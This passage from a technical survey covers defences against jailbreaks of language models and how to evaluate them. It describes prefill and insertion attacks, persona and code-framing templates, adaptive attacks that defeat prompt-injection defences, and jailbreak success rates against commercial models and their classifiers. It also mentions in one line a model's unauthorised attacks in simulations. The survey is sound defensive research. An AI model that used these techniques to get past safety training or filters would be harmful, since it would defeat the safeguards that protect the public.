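| Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery examples | 18.3% → 35.3% | 1.3% → 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worst case | 1.9% → 10.4% | 1.6% → 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recovery examples | 13.2% → 24.8% | 7.1% → 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst case | 0.3% → 6.6% | 13.8% → 29.2% |

Worst-case training is much better against insertions on all three models. Against prefills, it is no better on Llama-2 and clearly worse on Gemma. This may be because its candidate positions are spread across the whole refusal, so few training examples have harmful text at the very start. An obvious experiment would be to mix both kinds of example. Neither method works well against prefills of 100 tokens, twice the length used in training.

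On 200 HarmBench requests, worst-case training also cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%. But the comparison is with the original model, not with one trained on recovery examples, so the worst-case search may not be what caused these drops. Lyu and colleagues describe the method as a first attempt, and their main results include no scores for capability or over-refusal.

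### A curriculum for preference training

Preference training can also reach later tokens, because it lowers the probability of an entire rejected reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model being trained, π, with a fixed reference copy, π_ref. For a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻, its loss is

−ln σ(β [ln π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model comes to favour the safe reply more strongly than the reference does. Standard DPO takes the pairs in random order. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, instead start with the easy ones.

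The researchers measure each pair's difficulty using the model's reply to the same request before training. A separate language model converts this reply and the two in the pair into vectors that represent their meaning. A pair is easy if the model's reply is closer to the safe one and hard if it is closer to the unsafe one. They sort the pairs by difficulty and divide them into three stages. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a slowing rate, so that half the stage's pairs are in use after a quarter of its steps and 71% after half. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

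Cleaning the preference data before training left only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In one widely used dataset, an automated judge rated 82.2% of the preferred replies unsafe, because the labels only meant that these replies were safer than the alternatives. In another dataset, the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected replies safe, because people had rejected them as unhelpful.

To see how far into a reply the training reached, Kumar and colleagues measured the suppression of each token in 200 unsafe replies:

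δ(t) = ln p_before(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) − ln p_after(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

A positive value means that training made the token less likely, given the same harmful text before it. Averaged over positions 20 to 100 and three models, suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. On a natural-log scale, these values mean that the typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

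This measure covers only the exact wording of particular replies, so it can't show whether the model would refuse or just phrase the harmful answer differently. It is also close to the training objective, which directly rewards making rejected replies less likely. The curriculum raised suppression at almost every position and roughly tripled the total, perhaps because updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold, so the later tokens' share of the total did not grow.

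Tests of behaviour do show a benefit. With 20 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate was lower than with standard DPO on three models: 29.1% compared with 41.6% on Llama-3-8B, 23.5% compared with 60.0% on Qwen3-8B, and 15.3% compared with 34.2% on Yi-1.5-9B. The judge scored the prefilled words as well as the model's own, so under both methods it may have counted some replies that recovered as harmful.

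The main experiments used three models from which others had already removed refusal, so these results compare two ways of training it from scratch. On the ordinary releases, which already gave few harmful replies, the curriculum kept or slightly improved safety. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at about 1% or less.

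### Detaching the decision from the chat template

Much of the information that leads a model to refuse is in the post-instruction tokens, so an attack that disturbs them can prevent the refusal. To test whether the same safety check could operate during the reply, Leong and colleagues took harmfulness probes trained at the post-instruction tokens and applied them to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. Probes from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B still separated the two with fairly high accuracy, so the model represents harm similarly in both places.

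They then used a probe direction d to steer the model as it wrote. At each reply token with hidden state h, the rule is

if h · d > λ, replace h with h + α·d

The threshold λ determines when to act, and α sets the strength. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Attack | Gemma-2-9B, before → after | Llama-3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIM (persona) | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
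| AmpleGCG (suffixes written by a trained generator) | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

Leong and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The steering doesn't change the weights, so the model's first decision still depends on the chat template, and anyone running the model can leave the steering out. The experiment does suggest a goal for training, since a model that learned to apply its harmfulness signal throughout the reply would not need steering.

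The same study found that the harmfulness signal drops and stays low during successful jailbreaks, which is when it must exceed the threshold for the rule to work. A low enough threshold would catch these cases but might also trigger the rule on harmless replies. The main results don't include over-refusal or answer quality, so it is unclear how much harmless replies would suffer.

### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

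Some persona templates suppress the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while code framing suppresses both until the reply has begun. Chua and colleagues used this comparison to develop HARC, a training method intended to make the two signals rise together in both the prompt and the reply.

At selected layers, training measures two cosine similarities. The first, p_harm, compares the hidden state at the last token of the user's message with the harmfulness direction. The second, p_ref, compares the state at the post-instruction token with the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt the loss is

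L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Each term is zero once its similarity reaches the margin m. Suppose m is 0.5 and a persona prompt gives similarities of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal. The loss is 0.4, all of it from refusal. A code prompt with 0.0 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal would have a loss of 0.9, and training would raise both similarities. On harmless prompts the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), so training pushes both similarities down to zero or below.

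A second pair of directions does the same for the average hidden state over the first 32 reply tokens. This is meant to catch requests whose harm becomes visible only in the answer. One further term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and another penalises KL divergence from the original model on harmless replies. The KL term has the largest weight because general ability is what fine-tuning damages most easily. Training changes the hidden states that define the directions, so the method periodically re-estimates the directions and blends the new estimates with the old.

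Averaged over four attacks, HARC cut the attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. At that rate, an attack that worked half the time would work about 11% of the time. The researchers report that the HARC-trained models refused fewer harmless requests than the original models and were about as helpful overall.

"Coupling" is a slightly stronger word than the loss justifies, because the loss rewards each signal separately and doesn't require one to cause the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. Their evidence for it is that the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers of Llama-3.1-8B and stayed so in later ones. A stronger test would be to steer the model towards harmfulness before and after training, and check whether refusal follows more reliably afterwards.

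PAIR is harder to explain because it succeeded on the original model even though the refusal signal was present. HARC moves PAIR prompts into the region of ordinary harmful requests, but raising the harmfulness signal may not fix whatever allowed the model to comply despite its refusal signal. The reply-side loss also averages over only 32 tokens, so it may not cover the answer when a persona writes a refusal first.

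### Several refusal directions

Making the two directions more alike may let an attacker lower both with the same text. *Fail-Closed Alignment*, a 2026 paper, takes nearly the opposite approach and gives the model several separate ways to refuse. Each round of training identifies the refusal direction the model currently relies on and removes its effect while training continues, so the model has to learn to refuse along a new one. The name comes from engineering, where a system that fails closed stays safe when a part breaks.

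One attack weakened all five of the resulting directions by only 10–15%. Others weakened two of them by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%.

Suppose that refusal needs at least one direction to keep more than half its normal strength. A model with only one direction would answer if that direction were weakened by 58%. The five-direction model would still refuse, because three directions would keep 55% to 75% of their strength. Real models may combine the directions differently, and if a later layer adds them up, the benefit would be smaller.

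The figures also show that the directions don't fail independently. Every attack weakened all five, and the stronger ones reduced each by at least a quarter. Even if removing one direction leaves the others working, the same text can weaken them all, for example because they all depend on the same detection of harm. If they do, extra refusal directions would be of little use against persuasion or code framing, where detection often fails.

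### Deciding before the reply

*ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, accepts that a reply follows its opening, so it has the model assess the user's intent and decide whether to comply before replying. Training is meant to make that decision correct. Ma and colleagues found that when they forced the model to decide to refuse, its replies were always safe.

If a decision to refuse reliably leads to a safe reply, nearly all the remaining failures must follow a decision to comply. The weak point is now the decision and the assessment behind it, rather than the first words of the reply.

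If the model decides whether to refuse in a written assessment, after reading the whole conversation and before committing to an answer, it can use more computation than it has at the first token of a reply. A developer also knows where the decision is, and can train it, log it or check it with a second model. But a template can attack the assessment by supplying an innocent motive, and anyone who can write a prefill can write both the assessment and the decision. GPT-OSS-120B has a similar safeguard in its reasoning, and a prefill written in the style of that reasoning usually defeated it.

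### Known attacks and adaptive ones

Most of these methods have been tested only against attacks that already existed. Qi and colleagues used known types of attack, and they don't specify in their main results whether they ran GCG again on the retrained model or reused old suffixes. Lyu and colleagues designed the insertion attack themselves, but they also trained against it, and their other attacks were standard. Leong and colleagues tested three known attacks, and Ma and colleagues used existing multi-turn benchmarks to test ShallowDefend. Chua and colleagues limited their tests of HARC to attackers who can send prompts and reword them from turn to turn but don't have the weights.

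The curriculum study comes closest to an adaptive test because Kumar and colleagues reran the search for three attacks against each trained model, on 40 HarmBench requests. The three were PAIR, BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token, and an adaptive random search for suffixes. The prefills were fixed text, and the GCG suffixes came from the original chat models. The table separates the rerun attacks from the fixed ones, using averages calculated from the paper's results for each model.

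| Model | Fixed attacks, standard DPO → curriculum | Rerun attacks, standard DPO → curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33% → 20% | 34% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 18% | 49% → 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25% → 9% | 34% → 9% |

The improvement on Yi remains after a new search, but most of the improvement on Qwen3 disappears, though the estimate is imprecise with a sample of only 40 requests. The random search ran only once per request, without restarts, so an attacker who made more attempts would probably do better.

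Even the rerun suffix searches still optimised for an agreeable opening. An attacker who knew that the model could recover from such an opening would target later tokens as well. The corresponding attack on Fail-Closed Alignment would optimise a suffix to weaken all five directions at once.

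## Judging whether a defence works

A low attack success rate against known attacks may mean only that the attacks were weak or that the judge missed harmful replies. A useful evaluation gives readers enough information to rule out both explanations.

### Setting up the test

The tester should first state what the attacker can see and how many attempts per request, how much computing time and how much human effort the attacker can use. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see token probabilities and those who see only the finished text. Counting attempts alone can mislead, because some attacks also run a second model or calculate gradients.

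The tester then divides the jailbreak templates into a development set, for building the defence and choosing its thresholds, and a test set that stays unused until the defence is final. A random split makes the test too easy, because it can put persona templates that share most of their wording in both sets. The tester would do better to hold out a whole family, such as every persona template, and repeat the test with a different family held out each time. Kirch and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy on an attack method that was missing from their training data.

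A single success rate is also not enough to describe a family of attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies across the variants of an attack. If nine variants succeed 2% of the time and a tenth succeeds 90% of the time, the average is about 11%, but an attacker who finds the tenth will keep using it.

To measure over-refusal, evaluators need a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each harmful request, and they should test both with and without the template. The refusal rates below are for an invented defence.

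| Request | Plain | Inside the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98% | 95% |
| Harmless counterpart | 3% | 88% |

The bottom row shows that the defence mostly refuses the template, whatever it contains, even though the top row looks excellent. XSTest would not detect this problem because its questions are not wrapped in templates.

Running the same harmless requests with and without the defence also allows a paired comparison, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed. In a test of 200 requests, for example, 12 might change from answers to refusals and 4 from refusals to answers. Over-refusal would have risen by 4 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. The tester would need more requests before concluding that the defence caused the rise.

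### Scoring usefulness instead of non-refusal

The easiest way to score replies is to search for refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success. This overstates attack success because it counts replies that are incoherent, off topic or too vague to help anyone. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) cite a paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce the result, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

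Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, asks how useful the reply would be to the attacker. A judge model reads the request and the whole reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A non-refusal rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.375. Phrase matching would give it 1.

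Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies, covering 17 jailbreaks and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the replies by an average of 0.484, and StrongREJECT by only 0.012. Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it rated highest tended to produce less useful answers.

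The reason seems to be that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusal also damaged the model's abilities most. When the researchers put harmless exam questions inside the same jailbreaks, GPT-4o's scores fell most with those that prevented refusal most often.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy on five science benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. Matching stock refusal phrases is still an unreliable way to judge a defence, even with the stronger models, because a model trained to give safe partial answers may decline the harmful part without using any of those phrases.

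### Checking the judge

Judge models make mistakes too, so the tester has to compare their labels with people's on the kinds of reply they will score. These checks are typically small. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), three experts labelled 50 replies for each type of attack, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 98.3% of the time. Agreement may be lower on another model's replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people much less often on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3, while Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

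*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do little better than chance on replies to jailbreaks. The study used 6,642 human labels to test four judges on replies from four open-weight models, with five methods of attack. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to all the replies in an ordinary test, which would include plain refusals that any judge should recognise.

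Doubtful replies still matter a great deal because the attack success rate counts flagged replies. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, but the two percentages seem to be swapped.) The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported rate of 60% would become 13%. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, which generates many replies and selects the one most likely to be harmful, from the most successful attack to the least.

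Combining judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, all four nearly always agreed with one another and were still wrong.

The precision correction can only lower a success rate, but judges also miss harmful replies. If A is the share of replies flagged, f the false-positive rate and g the share of harmful replies missed, a correction for both errors is

true rate = (A − f) / (1 − f − g)

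Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured both error rates for the judge that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, uses to test commercial models. Their staff labelled 600 replies, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them. They counted a reply as a successful attack if it gave usable instructions, even after an opening apology, but not if it only agreed to help and then gave nothing useful. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful replies and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. With those error rates, a measured success rate of 50% would mean a true rate of about 64%. This correction is rough because the researchers deliberately included many successful attacks in the sample, and error rates may differ in a complete test.

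### What zero successes can show

Suppose 100 independent jailbreak attempts all fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Attackers can also try more than once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts:

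P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a jailbreak succeeds in 3% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 78%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a success rate of about 0.1% per attempt, and demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

The formula also applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies, it has a 69% chance of flagging at least one of 50. A study that counts a request as answered when the judge flags any reply could therefore report a high attack success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

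When some attempts succeed, a Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. For an observed rate q in n attempts, it runs between

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses this interval because the usual approximation works badly for rates near 0 or 1. For no successes in 100 attempts, the usual approximation gives a range from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. (The upper limit is above 3% because the interval is two-sided.)

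All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The average rate is α / (α + β), and the chance of at least one success in K attempts on the same request is

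P = 1 − Π_{i=0}^{K−1} (β + i) / (α + β + i)

With α = 0.3 and β = 9.7, the average success rate is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on the same request succeeds is only 43%, because many requests are almost impossible to jailbreak. The 78% figure still applies to an attacker who tries a new, randomly chosen request each time and wants an answer to any of them. A report should therefore state the number of requests and the number of attempts on each, not just the total number of attempts.

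Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons do not meet this requirement. For example, Struppek and colleagues' best-of-five prefill rates can't be compared with rates from a test that uses one reply per request.

### Attacks designed for the defence

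An adaptive test repeats the attack with the defence in place and lets the attacker change tactics in response. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, using automated attacks and human testers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Most of the 12 defences protect against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

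| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
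| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76–95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text diverts a second model | Bypassed in every case |

A fixed set of old attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Those low rates came from the choice of attacks rather than from the judge, since the researchers checked every successful new attack by hand. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and full details raised that to 95%.

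Of the defences tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly jailbreak defences, so the study is stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about jailbreak defences in general. The rates aren't comparable because the benchmarks differed. Nasr and colleagues placed no tight limit on computing, which is reasonable for finding out whether a defence can fail but doesn't show how much computing an attack would need.

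People did better than the automated search. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time. Human testers, drawn from a competition with more than 500 participants, collectively succeeded every time, though a single tester would presumably have done worse.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily attack. Even if designers make a serious attempt to break their defence and fail, that is only weak evidence that it is safe. JBShield, for example, withstood its designers' adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B but not a later, stronger attack.

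### What a multiple-choice score measures

Some safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them without a judge. When the questions are about a hazardous subject, the score shows how much the model knows and is willing to reveal by choosing an option. When they ask which action is safe, the score measures whether the model recognises the safe action, not whether it would take it.

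The score can't show whether the model would refuse an open-ended version of the same question, because an instruction to answer with a letter can suppress refusal. It also can't show whether the model would write usable instructions. A tester therefore needs to ask open-ended versions of the questions and have judges score the complete replies.

Multiple-choice questions are better for measuring how much ability survives a jailbreak, and Zhu and colleagues used them in all five of their benchmarks. Their figures may understate the loss because guessing earns some marks. On questions with four options, a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative loss of 25%. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, the fall is from 55 points to 35, a loss of 36%. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, which requires the model to act rather than choose an answer, some of the same jailbreaks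 reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

### Resistance of current frontier models

The most detailed outside results come from Timm and colleagues, who tested commercial models in June and July 2026. They combined 67 common jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

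| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences between developers are far too large to be due to chance. The cost estimates are less certain because they are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

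The two zeros don't rule out universal attacks. With no success among 1,000 random attacks, up to 0.3% of possible combinations could still be universal. The researchers put the number of combinations at over 100 million, so up to about 300,000 could work. They also tested only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model.

Random search found no universal attack in biology on any of the four models. The judge may have missed some successful attacks, since it failed to catch a third of the harmful biology replies in the validation sample. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would appear to work only 67% of the time, below the 75% threshold. The judge can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten such attacks on the older Grok 4.3 when the expert chose the attacks. Filters may also have contributed, as all four providers' interfaces blocked more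 than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model could reply.

For Claude Fable 5, the interface blocked every plain request in all five domains. This result is therefore evidence about Anthropic's whole system, but little evidence of how often the model itself would refuse. Timm and colleagues didn't report tests on matched harmless requests, so how much the blocking hinders ordinary users, such as biologists, is unknown.

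The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found one in every system it had tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies also found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. AISI's experts can adapt their attacks as they work, so their successes don't conflict with FAR.AI's two zeros.

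These outside jailbreak results don't cover the newest models. AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but they concern unauthorised attacks the model carried out in simulations, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

Developers' own figures should be judged separately, because a company chooses what to test and publish. Selective reporting is a smaller concern with Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, because they report a serious weakness in the company's safeguards. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that AISI described in February 2026, got past the deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on which of three Claude models the classifiers protected. The attack reduced those models' accuracy on the benchmarks by less than 5%.

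With only 25 requests, the Wilson interval for the 92% figure runs from 75% to 98%. The figure also counts every exchange that the classifier didn't block, so it could include some in which Claude itself refused. The three models tested (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) are older than Fable 5, and Anthropic may have improved its classifiers since then.

### Whether findings from small models apply

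Outside testers can't repeat the small-model studies of harmfulness and refusal on Claude, GPT or Gemini because they can't access those models' hidden states. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes show that Claude and Gemini hold usable information about harm, but they don't show whether a template interrupts refusal in those models as it does in Llama-3.1-8B.

In a behavioural test that comes somewhat closer, Timm and colleagues asked each of the four models to classify all 360 plain requests as harmful or harmless. Only one of the 1,440 results was "harmless". For Claude Fable 5 this may reveal nothing about the model, because the researchers counted a blocked question as a "harmful" rating. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both rated nearly every request as harmful, yet many attacks got answers to at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

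That would fit either a model that detects harm but fails to refuse, or one that stops detecting the harm once the request is inside a jailbreak, since the researchers asked only about plain requests. Asking the same question about harmful and harmless requests inside the same successful template would help to separate these explanations without access to hidden states. The model's written answer might still differ from the signal that controls refusal, so a conclusive test would require the developer to measure and change the hidden states.
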